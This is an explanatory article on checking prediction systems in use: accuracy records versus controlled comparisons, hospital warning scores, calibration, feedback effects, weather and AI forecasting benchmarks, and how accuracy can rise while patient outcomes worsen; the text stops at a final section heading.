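# Checking Prediction Systems in Use: Accuracy Records and Controlled Comparison

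## Two ways to check a prediction system in use

A prediction system is a model or rule that makes forecasts about individual cases for people or machines to act on. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are about to get worse, schools to find pupils likely to drop out, and banks to price loans. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial (Liu, Raji et al., 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

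There are two ways to check a prediction system in use. An accuracy check compares its past predictions with the outcomes later recorded. A controlled comparison compares the outcomes of cases handled with the system to those of similar cases handled without it. Most systems get only the accuracy check, which needs little beyond stored predictions and ordinary records.

### One warning score, two questions

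In 2011 Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis ran both checks on the same warning score. The score estimated each patient's chance of needing intensive care from vital signs, laboratory results and other routine data, and a computer generated an alert when the estimate passed a threshold. *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports on about 20,000 patients on eight general wards.

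Were the predictions right? Broadly, yes. Of the 2,353 patients with an alert, 244 died (10.4%). Of the 17,678 without one, 206 died (1.2%).

The researchers used a separate controlled comparison to test whether the alerts helped patients. They paired eight wards by past alert rates and randomly chose one ward from each pair to receive alerts. On those four wards, the alert went to the charge nurse's pager, and the nurse was to assess the patient and contact the doctor. On the other four, the computer generated alerts in the same way but stored them unsent. Among patients with an alert, 127 of 1,194 (10.6%) died on the wards where nurses were paged, compared with 117 of 1,159 (10.1%) on the other wards. Neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care differed significantly between the two groups.

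This result does not rule out a modest benefit. Assuming patients' outcomes were independent, the counts are consistent with anything from about two percentage points fewer deaths to three points more, and the uncertainty is wider still because there were only four wards on each side. Still, the alert identified patients at nearly nine times the usual risk of death but made no visible difference to how many died. Bailey and colleagues suspected that paging a nurse, with no specific treatment attached, was too weak a response.

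A programme can also seem to work when its prediction score is mediocre. The Epic Deterioration Index is a warning score built into the records software of hundreds of hospitals. When Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six such scores on 362,926 hospital stays, the Epic index ranked near the bottom, behind a simple points score that needs no computer. Yet Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 hospitals introduced the index. Other changes over the period could explain some of this before-and-after difference, and the researchers credit the whole programme of staff training and automatic calls to emergency teams. At Stanford, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness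 of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, found fewer emergencies among patients just above the index's alert threshold than the trend among patients below it would predict, but no clear change in deaths.

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* notes that early warning scores often fail to improve outcomes once hospitals deploy them. One exception is a trial, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, that randomised 74 hospital units. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with a score based on nurses' notes and 0.95% without it.

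### What "accurate" means

Accuracy covers several properties, and a score can have some without the others. In a hypothetical example, a score gives five patients a 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of getting worse, and the first and third do.

Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank cases. The usual measure is the AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which equals the chance that a random case with the outcome scores above a random case without it. Here two patients got worse and three did not, which makes six such pairs. The forecasts rank five of the six correctly, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Barnes-Jewish score had an AUC of 0.88 on old records, and the Epic index had an AUC of 0.81 in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues.

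Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If 200 patients get a forecast of 30%, about 60 of them should get worse. Five patients are too few to check calibration at each forecast level, but the total gives a rough idea. The forecasts add up to 1.6 expected cases, and there were 2. Halving every forecast would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but the expected total would drop to 0.8, and anyone using these forecasts to plan staffing would have far too few staff. A system that gives all five patients 40% has the opposite problem. It is calibrated on average, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every patient the same forecast.

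The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The original forecasts score 0.17, the halved ones 0.25, and a flat 40% for everyone 0.24. The halved forecasts score slightly worse than the flat forecast, even though they rank people well and the flat forecast doesn't rank them at all. The score alone doesn't show why, which is one reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting discrimination and calibration separately.

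Once a threshold turns forecasts into alerts, two more measures apply. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that got an alert. At Barnes-Jewish, this was 244 of the 450 patients who died, or 54%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that the outcome followed, which was 244 of 2,353, or 10.4%. Raising one measure usually lowers the other. Edelson and colleagues found that raising the Epic index's threshold from 41 to 54 increased positive predictive value from 6.3% to 14.5% but cut sensitivity from 51% to 24%. The percentage of correct calls is of little use when the outcome is rare. At Barnes-Jewish, the alerts classified 88% of patients correctly, but never raising an alert would have classified 98% correctly.

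### Policies and counterfactual outcomes

None of these measures accounts for what people did in response to a prediction. That depends on the policy, which is the rule that determines what people do with a prediction or without one. One policy is to page the charge nurse when the score passes the threshold, and another is to let ward staff use their own judgement. Finding out whether a system helps means finding out which of two policies gives better outcomes.

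Y1 is a case's outcome with treatment, and Y0 is the same case's outcome without it. In the St. Louis trial, "treatment" means that a nurse receives the alert, along with whatever follows from that. Every patient has both Y1 and Y0 in principle, but only one of them happens. The other is the counterfactual outcome. The average effect of treatment is the average of Y1 − Y0, but no patient's record contains that difference.

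If the outcome is death, patients fall into four groups: those who would die with or without treatment, those who would live with or without it, those who would live only if treated, and those who would die only if treated. When a treated patient goes home, the record doesn't show whether the treatment saved them or they would have lived anyway. The Barnes-Jewish accuracy figures could therefore be the same whether the pages saved a hundred people or no one.

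Random assignment avoids this problem for groups, though never for individuals. When chance alone decides who gets the treatment, both groups have the same mix of the four sorts, apart from chance differences, and are similarly balanced on traits that nobody measured. The untreated group's average therefore estimates what would have happened to the treated group without treatment. In ordinary records, the two groups may differ from the start. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, who may well do worse than the rest even when the treatment helps them.

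The notation also distinguishes risk from benefit. A rule that treats the patients at highest risk ranks them by their expected Y0. The rule that does the most good ranks them by the expected difference between Y1 and Y0, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a risk forecast estimates only Y0. Many systems do not estimate even that, because their developers train them on past outcomes without regard to who got treatment. Their forecasts therefore partly reflect the treatment policy in place at the time.

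### From prediction to record

The path from a forecast to the data that people later use to judge it looks like this:

```
prediction ──> action ──> outcome ──> record
                 │                      ▲
                 └──────────────────────┘
```

If the first arrow is missing, the system doesn't influence its own accuracy check. Weather forecasting is an example, because acting on tomorrow's forecast doesn't change the weather. A hospital can remove the arrow by running a score in silent mode, which means storing its predictions without showing them to anyone who could act on them.

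People use a prediction system so that they can act on its predictions and change outcomes, but those changes also make its accuracy harder to check. A prediction's causal effect on the outcome it predicts is called outcome performativity. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In the first, a forecast that a discharged patient will soon be back prompts extra follow-up, and the patient stays well. The prediction is self-defeating, and it looks like an error in the record. In the second, a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. This prediction looks like a success, although it is self-fulfilling.

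In the St. Louis data, the death rate among patients with an alert is also the alert's positive predictive value for death. If the pages had saved half of the patients with an alert who would otherwise have died, the positive predictive value on the paging wards would have fallen to about 5%, and an accuracy check would have counted this as worse performance by the score. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that accuracy can also hold steady or rise while patients fare worse. A controlled comparison avoids this problem because it measures the effect of action on outcome.

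The lower arrow, from action straight to record, can spoil both checks. An action may determine whether anyone sees the outcome, or the recorded "outcome" may itself be partly an action. Transfer to intensive care, for example, is a sign that a patient is getting worse, but a good doctor may also order it after a timely warning. In the 11 hospitals that adopted the Epic index, emergency-team visits to high-risk patients rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, because the alerts called the teams automatically. Counting those visits as bad outcomes would have made the programme look harmful, even though fewer patients died after it began. Death is a safer measure, since hospitals record it whether or not anyone saw an alert.

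### Four kinds of fault

A prediction system in use can go wrong in four ways, and the two checks are not equally good at finding them.

1. Wrong predictions. The forecasts do not match what happens. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside test found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of everyone in hospital. An accuracy check is the right tool for this.

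2. The wrong target. The forecasts are right, but about something other than what matters. Health systems in the US chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Against actual costs the predictions looked well calibrated for Black and white patients alike. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. Researchers found the disparity only when they repeated the accuracy check with direct measures of health. A controlled comparison would have missed it too if it had counted only costs.

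3. Harmful use of correct predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped. They die early, as forecast. Of the two checks, only a controlled comparison can expose this. The alerts in St. Louis are a mild relative of the same fault: sound predictions, put to a use that brought no measurable benefit.

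4. A record distorted by the system itself. A bank that lends only to applicants with good scores never learns which of the others would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. A readmission that follow-up care prevented goes down as a false alarm. Here the evidence is at fault, whatever the quality of the forecasts, and an accuracy check may condemn a good system or pass a bad one.

### Drift, feedback and the withheld group

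Accuracy also changes over time, for two reasons that look alike in the data. Drift is a change in cases, practice or outcomes that the system did not cause, such as Fybish and Susnjak's example of an ageing population. Feedback is a change that the system did cause, such as the drop in readmissions after its warnings. Either may weaken the old link between a patient's features and the outcome, and lower the measured accuracy.

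But drift and feedback need different remedies. The standard remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent records. After feedback, the patients with the highest scores in those records mostly stayed well because they received follow-up care. A model retrained without accounting for that care will score such patients as safe, and they will lose the care that kept them well. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) tested six ways of monitoring a system that alters its own data, combining three criteria with two data sources. The six behaved differently in simulation, so a hospital has to decide what it wants to detect before it starts monitoring.

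A withheld group, made up of randomly chosen cases whose predictions are not shown, helps to tell drift from feedback. Many papers call this a hold-out set, which is confusing because developers use the same phrase for a model's test data. The St. Louis study had both. Its test data were half of the hospital's records from 2007 to early 2010, which the researchers kept out of training and used to check how well the finished model ranked new patients. Those patients were treated before the new alerts existed, so their records could not show the effect of sending them. The withheld group was the four wards where the alerts went unsent in 2011. Drift would have affected all eight wards equally, while feedback should have affected only the wards where nurses carried the pager. A fall in accuracy on all eight wards would therefore suggest drift, and a fall on the paging wards alone would suggest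 feedback. The two are harder to separate if doctors who learn from the alerts on one ward also work on another, because some of the feedback then reaches the withheld group.

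## Track records of forecasts that do not affect the outcome

An accuracy check is enough to judge predictions, without a withheld group, when six conditions hold: the forecast does not affect the outcome, the record includes every outcome, the recording does not depend on the forecast, the recorded outcome is the one that matters, there are many cases, and conditions stay stable.

If a forecaster states each evening the chance of rain at an airport the next day, and an automatic gauge measures the rain that falls, then after a few years anyone can compare the forecasts with the measurements and see how good the forecasts are.

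If the forecasts are about flooded basements instead of rain, good warnings can look wrong because residents put out sandbags and prevent the flooding. Widely published forecasts can change behaviour in the same way. If the gauge tends to fail in downpours, the record will lack many of the wettest days, and sound forecasts of heavy rain will look too high. If an observer reads the gauge only when the forecast mentions rain, rain on days forecast to be dry is never recorded, and the forecaster seems never to miss any.

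A forecaster's excellent record at the airport may not show how accurate the forecasts are for a fruit grower in the hills, where rain may fall while the airport stays dry. Ten days of forecasts are too few to distinguish skill from luck. A record from a run of dry summers is a poor guide to the forecaster's accuracy in a wet summer, or to how well the forecaster's new computer model works.

More data fixes a shortage of cases. But when the sandbags, the broken gauge or the selective observer distort the records, ten years of data lead to the same wrong conclusion as one year, with more apparent certainty.

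### How weather services check their forecasts

Weather forecasting comes closest to meeting all six conditions. A tropical cyclone forecast gives the position of the storm's centre at fixed times ahead, and the track error is the distance between that position and the real one. The Met Office's *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* describes checking these forecasts at 12-hour steps, up to seven days ahead, against storm positions from warning centres in Japan and the United States. Those centres follow a storm whatever the Met Office model predicted, so whether its position is recorded does not depend on the forecast.

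The US National Hurricane Center also reviews each season after it ends. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (2025), the center's staff write a detailed report on each storm, then examine the errors and biases of the official forecasts and of the computer models that forecasters consulted.

Some storms are harder to predict than others, so these reviews also measure skill, which is the improvement over a simple baseline method on the same storms. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center found that its errors in forecasting storm intensity were larger than the five-year average, particularly when storms strengthened rapidly, but its skill stayed near record levels because the season's storms were hard to predict. Its track forecasts were more accurate than the five-year average at every lead time, so a good record on track does not guarantee a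 good record on intensity.

The same checks now cover AI weather models. A conventional model solves the equations of atmospheric physics, while an AI model learns patterns from decades of past weather. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) reviews the models that forecasting agencies have put into service. The US weather agency NOAA introduced AIGFS in December 2025. It produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources of the agency's physics model, GFS. The European forecasting centre reports that its AI model predicts cyclone tracks up to 20% better than physics models.

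Google DeepMind's hurricane model has the most striking record. TechSpot reported preliminary results from Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, who compared forecasts for 13 named storms in 2025. The average five-day track error was 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's model and 360 for GFS. Over the whole 2025 season, the official forecasts beat most models, but DeepMind's was slightly better than the official forecasts at short range. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026 DeepMind's model was ahead of every other publicly available model and of the official track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

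This comparison shows which forecast is more accurate, but not how much the AI model has improved the official forecasts. The hurricane centre's staff began using DeepMind's output in 2025, so measuring the improvement would require official forecasts made without it.

A season's average error can also obscure poor forecasts of rare conditions. Lee describes a May 2026 study in *Science Advances* in which HRES, the European centre's physics model, consistently forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than three AI models. Record-breaking weather falls outside the past weather an AI model learned from, so a low average error on ordinary days is weak evidence of how well the model will forecast it.

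### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 70 of the events will happen, though the number will vary by chance. The standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A count from 61 to 79, within about two standard errors of 70, is consistent with a true rate of 70%.

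Suppose the true rate is 60%. The expected count of 60 lies just outside that range, so the check would detect the fault only a little more than half the time. With 400 forecasts, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, and the check would detect the fault almost every time.

The formula assumes that the events are independent, but real forecasts often come in clusters. Twenty forecasts for one hurricane tend to go wrong together. If the 100 forecasts come in ten groups of ten, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, they carry as much information as 36 independent forecasts. The standard error rises to 7.7 points, and even a true rate of 55% becomes hard to rule out. For the same reason, McNoldy's 13 storms are a small sample, however many forecasts each storm received. But the gap he found was more than twofold, and DeepMind's lead in 2026 makes luck a poor explanation.

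### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to remember how forecasters did in disasters and rarely judge them by season-long averages. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026, DeepMind's model placed the landfall of Hurricane Isaias in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models pointed to southeastern Louisiana. One storm is a tiny sample, and choosing storms because they were disasters adds a bias that a larger sample chosen the same way would not remove.

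*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only on the disasters that occurred rewards people who always predict disaster. Someone who forecasts a hurricane every day has a perfect record on the days when one arrives. Forecasters can also be held personally responsible after a disaster. After the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

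The paper uses 10,000 simulated outcomes to demonstrate the problem. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a larger part that nobody can. The outcomes average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster predicts the knowable part. A second forecaster always predicts 0. A third, the "extremist", predicts the knowable part plus 2.5.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
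|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist performs by far the worst across all outcomes but the best on the highest 5% of them, beating even a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the same information.

This happens because chance contributes a lot to extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages only 0.67, a third of it, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.33 on average. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is too high by only 1.17. But when forecasters can know nearly everything that drives the outcome, the perfect forecast is more accurate on the extreme cases too.

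One remedy is to sort cases by forecast instead of by outcome, as a calibration check does. False alarms then count along with hits. For forecasts that assign a probability to every possible value, Lerch and colleagues also recommend scores that emphasise extreme values without selecting extreme outcomes. One of them is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. This adds up Brier scores for every threshold z. Setting the weight w(z) to 1 above 1.64 and to 0 below it puts all the emphasis on the top 5% of the range, but every case still counts, including those where nothing extreme happened. On this score, where lower is better, the perfect forecaster gets 0.018 and the extremist 0.575.

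The dilemma also applies to the finding that HRES beats AI models on record-breaking weather. A model that exaggerates every hot, cold or windy spell would score well on the days when records were broken. HRES may well be better at extremes, but a fair test would also count the days on which each model forecast a record that did not occur.

### Language models on live questions

Language models now forecast elections, interest rates and armed conflicts. The best way to test them is to record their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and score them later, as weather services do with their own models.

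The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of AI bots with a team of professional forecasters on the same questions, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means that the two probabilities were equal, and a score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

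The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. If the bot and professional teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places. The bot team consists of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

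On August 20, 2026, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes language models as close to the best human forecasters, although de Neufville had written a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

A second live test, ForecastBench, compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. By July 2026 the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark mixes questions generated from data series,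 such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market and forecasting-site questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the newest models answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound, because a tie with that 2024 sample is weaker evidence than a tie with a team answering the same questions today.

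A further problem is that systems can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for each market question, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11, 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast did not reliably beat it either. A system can therefore match human experts on these questions without adding any information to the market price.

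Metaculus's test avoids both problems because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots at about the same time, and the bots cannot see their answers. Its 2026 results are the better evidence that the best bots, as a team, now forecast about as well as a team of experts. The questions resolve within months, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

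### How tests on past questions mislead

Live tests are slow, so developers often use backtesting, which tests a model on questions whose answers are already known and allows it only information from before a chosen date. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used backtesting to support an early claim of parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways such tests can overstate a model's forecasting ability.

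The way testers choose questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A tester in 2025 can use the question because its answer is known. The queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been known in 2025, and a model given the test date can answer "no" correctly without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

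Questions that researchers write from news reports after the events have a similar flaw, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from that dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right.

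Searching the web can also reveal information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to pages from January to September 2024. It returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Correct dates don't fully solve this, because today's search engines rank old pages using what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently showed results about the city's virology institute, which drew worldwide attention only after the pandemic began.

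The model may also have information about events after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's official cutoff is October 2023, but when the researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

Some faults affect live tests as well. If many questions depend on the same election, a model that treats one result as certain has a good chance of topping the ranking and an equal chance of doing terribly. When many models are ranked, the top one will tend to be a model that took this risk and was lucky. The questions can also be concentrated in a few topics. In a published breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, half came from a single database of armed conflicts. Paleka and colleagues do not prove that any of these faults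 produced a particular model's good score, but they argue that a backtest cannot rule them out, which makes the newer live results much stronger evidence.

### Quality and value

Even a sound live test reduces many forecasts to a score that may not reflect what a user needs. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but is moderately good on the even-odds questions gets a better score, about 0.10, although someone preparing for disasters would prefer the first forecaster.

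The standard terms for this problem come from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency, quality and value. Consistency is agreement with what the forecaster believes, quality is agreement with what happens, and value is the benefit to people who use the forecast to make decisions. An accuracy check measures quality, but value need not rise with any single measure of quality.

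In a hypothetical example, frost strikes on 10 of 100 nights, and each frost costs the owner of an unprotected orchard $8,000. System A gives a 33% chance of frost on 30 nights, including all 10 with frost, and 0% on the others. System B gives 100% on five nights, all with frost, and about 5% on the other 95, which include the remaining five nights with frost. Both systems are calibrated, and B has the better Brier score, 0.047 against 0.067.

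An owner who wants the lowest average cost should protect the trees whenever the chance of frost times $8,000 exceeds the cost of protection. If protection costs $1,000 a night, that means acting on any forecast above 12.5%. If it costs $5,000, it means acting only above 62.5%. The total costs over the 100 nights are:

| Cost of protection per night | No forecasts | System A | System B | Perfect forecasts |
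|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $80,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| $5,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $65,000 | $50,000 |
| No protection available | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

When protection is cheap, A is worth $15,000 more than B despite its worse Brier score, because A never misses a frost. A is worth nothing when protection is expensive, because its forecasts never justify the cost. An owner who cannot protect the trees gains nothing even from perfect forecasts.

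The orchard's losses, unlike the frosts, depend on what the owner does with the forecast. Similarly, a hurricane's death toll, unlike its path, depends on how people respond to the forecast. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) states that its model can give an extra day of warning. We can confirm the extra day from track errors, but we would need a controlled comparison to find out how many lives it saves.

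## What theory shows: accuracy can rise while outcomes get worse

When people act on a forecast, its accuracy and the welfare of the people it concerns can move in opposite directions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. A patient either gets a treatment or doesn't, and an outcome either happens or doesn't. The model uses one yes-or-no feature of each patient, such as whether a tumour grows fast, so it makes only two different forecasts. Patients whose forecast is above a threshold get the treatment.

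The analysis assumes that doctors treated either everyone or no one before they had the model, that they treat only one of the two groups afterwards, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment therefore changes, so any change in the model's AUC comes from that group's outcomes.

### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

The paper's main example is a cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients with the longest predicted survival. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When all patients got radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survived for six months. A model trained on such records predicts 70% six-month survival for slow-growing tumours and 50% for fast-growing ones.

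The centre wants to reduce overtreatment, so it sets a threshold of 60% and stops treating fast tumours. Radiation had worked on those tumours, so survival in the fast group falls to 20%. The slow group still receives radiation, which doesn't improve its survival, and its survival rate stays at 70%.

Before the change there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, so there were 9,600 ways to pair a survivor with a patient who died. The survivor had the higher forecast in 3,500 of these pairs (70 × 50) and the lower forecast in 1,500 (50 × 30), and the forecasts were tied in the other 4,600. Ties count as half, so the AUC was (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or 0.60. After the change there were 90 survivors and 110 deaths, which gave 9,900 pairs. The survivor had the higher forecast in 5,600 and the lower forecast in 600, and 3,700 were tied, so the AUC was 0.75.

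Overall survival has dropped from 60% to 45%, while the model's ranking has gone from poor to fairly good. The same numbers show what other policies would have done:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Slow tumours only (the model's policy) | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |
| Fast tumours only | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
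| No one | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

The model's policy leads to as many deaths as abolishing radiotherapy, and half the patients still suffer the side effects. Treating only fast tumours would have halved radiotherapy use without causing any more deaths. Anyone who chose between these policies by AUC would pick one of the two policies with more deaths.

The centre is imaginary, but doctors do ration treatment this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook because they expect treatment to be futile. The doctors may be right, but a poor prognosis alone does not show that treatment would not help.

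### A warning that works

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case. A model forecasts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours, and doctors respond by giving those patients fluids and hydrocortisone.

Suppose that without early treatment, 40% of the high-risk half of patients and 10% of the low-risk half would develop low blood pressure. The model ranks the patients with an AUC of 0.70. Doctors then treat the high-risk half early, and the rate there falls to 15%. The overall rate falls from 25% to 12.5%. The AUC also falls, to 0.56, not much better than guessing, because the two halves now develop low blood pressure at similar rates.

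A more effective treatment would make the model appear even less accurate. If the treatment cut the rate in the high-risk half to 5%, those patients would be safer than those in the low-risk half, and the AUC would be 0.41. If a hospital then withdrew the model for poor performance, the rate would return to its old level. Balcarcel and colleagues write that the models with the most successful interventions may have the lowest accuracy once in use.

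### When a change in AUC means harm

With a yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, where specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that got the lower forecast. For two groups of equal size this gives

AUC = 1/2 + (a − b) / (8p(1 − p)),

where a is the outcome rate in the group with the higher forecast, b is the rate in the other group and p is the overall rate. For the radiotherapy patients after the change, this is 0.5 + 0.5 / (8 × 0.45 × 0.55), or 0.75 as before. If one group's rate stays fixed, the AUC rises whenever a − b grows and falls whenever it shrinks.

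Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This definition applies to a whole model, and it covers more than predictions that bring about their own outcomes, since even a model that changes nothing qualifies. They call a model harmful if its use makes the outcome worse for one of the groups. Since the other group's outcomes don't change, the average outcome also gets worse.

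Their main result is that some models are both. The AUC cannot fall if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, and it must fall if the treatment makes that outcome less likely in both groups. So if a hospital reserves a helpful treatment for the patients with the best chance of survival, the AUC will always stay the same or rise. Any rise comes from patients who lost the treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, and from patients who gained it if the hospital used to treat no one. These results hold however well the model ranked patients in old records, so a high AUC in testing does not protect patients from harm.

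A change in AUC therefore has no fixed meaning. To interpret it, an analyst also needs to know whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whom doctors treated before. The researchers list the eight combinations:

| Predicted outcome, and who now gets treatment | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | AUC | Effect of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good; patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Poor-outlook group loses it | Rises | Harmful |
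| Good; patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Poor-outlook group loses it | Falls | Beneficial |
| Good; patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Good-outlook group gains it | Rises | Beneficial |
| Good; patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Good-outlook group gains it | Falls | Harmful |
| Bad; patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Low-risk group loses it | Rises | Beneficial |
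| Bad; patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Low-risk group loses it | Falls | Harmful |
| Bad; patients at high risk | Treat no one | High-risk group gains it | Rises | Harmful |
| Bad; patients at high risk | Treat no one | High-risk group gains it | Falls | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example is the first row and the sepsis warning is the last. Half of the rises in AUC and half of the falls are harmful.

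The researchers also ran a simulation to see whether models cause harm while their AUC rises only under extreme conditions. They varied how common the feature was, how strongly it affected the outcome, how well the treatment worked and how much its effect differed between the two groups. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5, an ordinary range for medicine. Across more than 4,600 combinations, the pattern of harm and benefit matched the table. Harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and some gained more than 0.1 in AUC. They also appeared with treatments that help patients on average, which are the kind regulators approve.

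The table adds little in practice. If the mix of patients is the same and only the policy has changed, comparing survival before and after shows directly whether the change helped or harmed patients, and by how much. In the radiotherapy example, counting deaths would reveal the harm. If other things have changed too, they can distort the AUC as easily as the death rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for working out afterwards whether a hospital did harm by deploying a model without a proper test, and do not recommend it for judging new models.

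### Calibration before and after deployment

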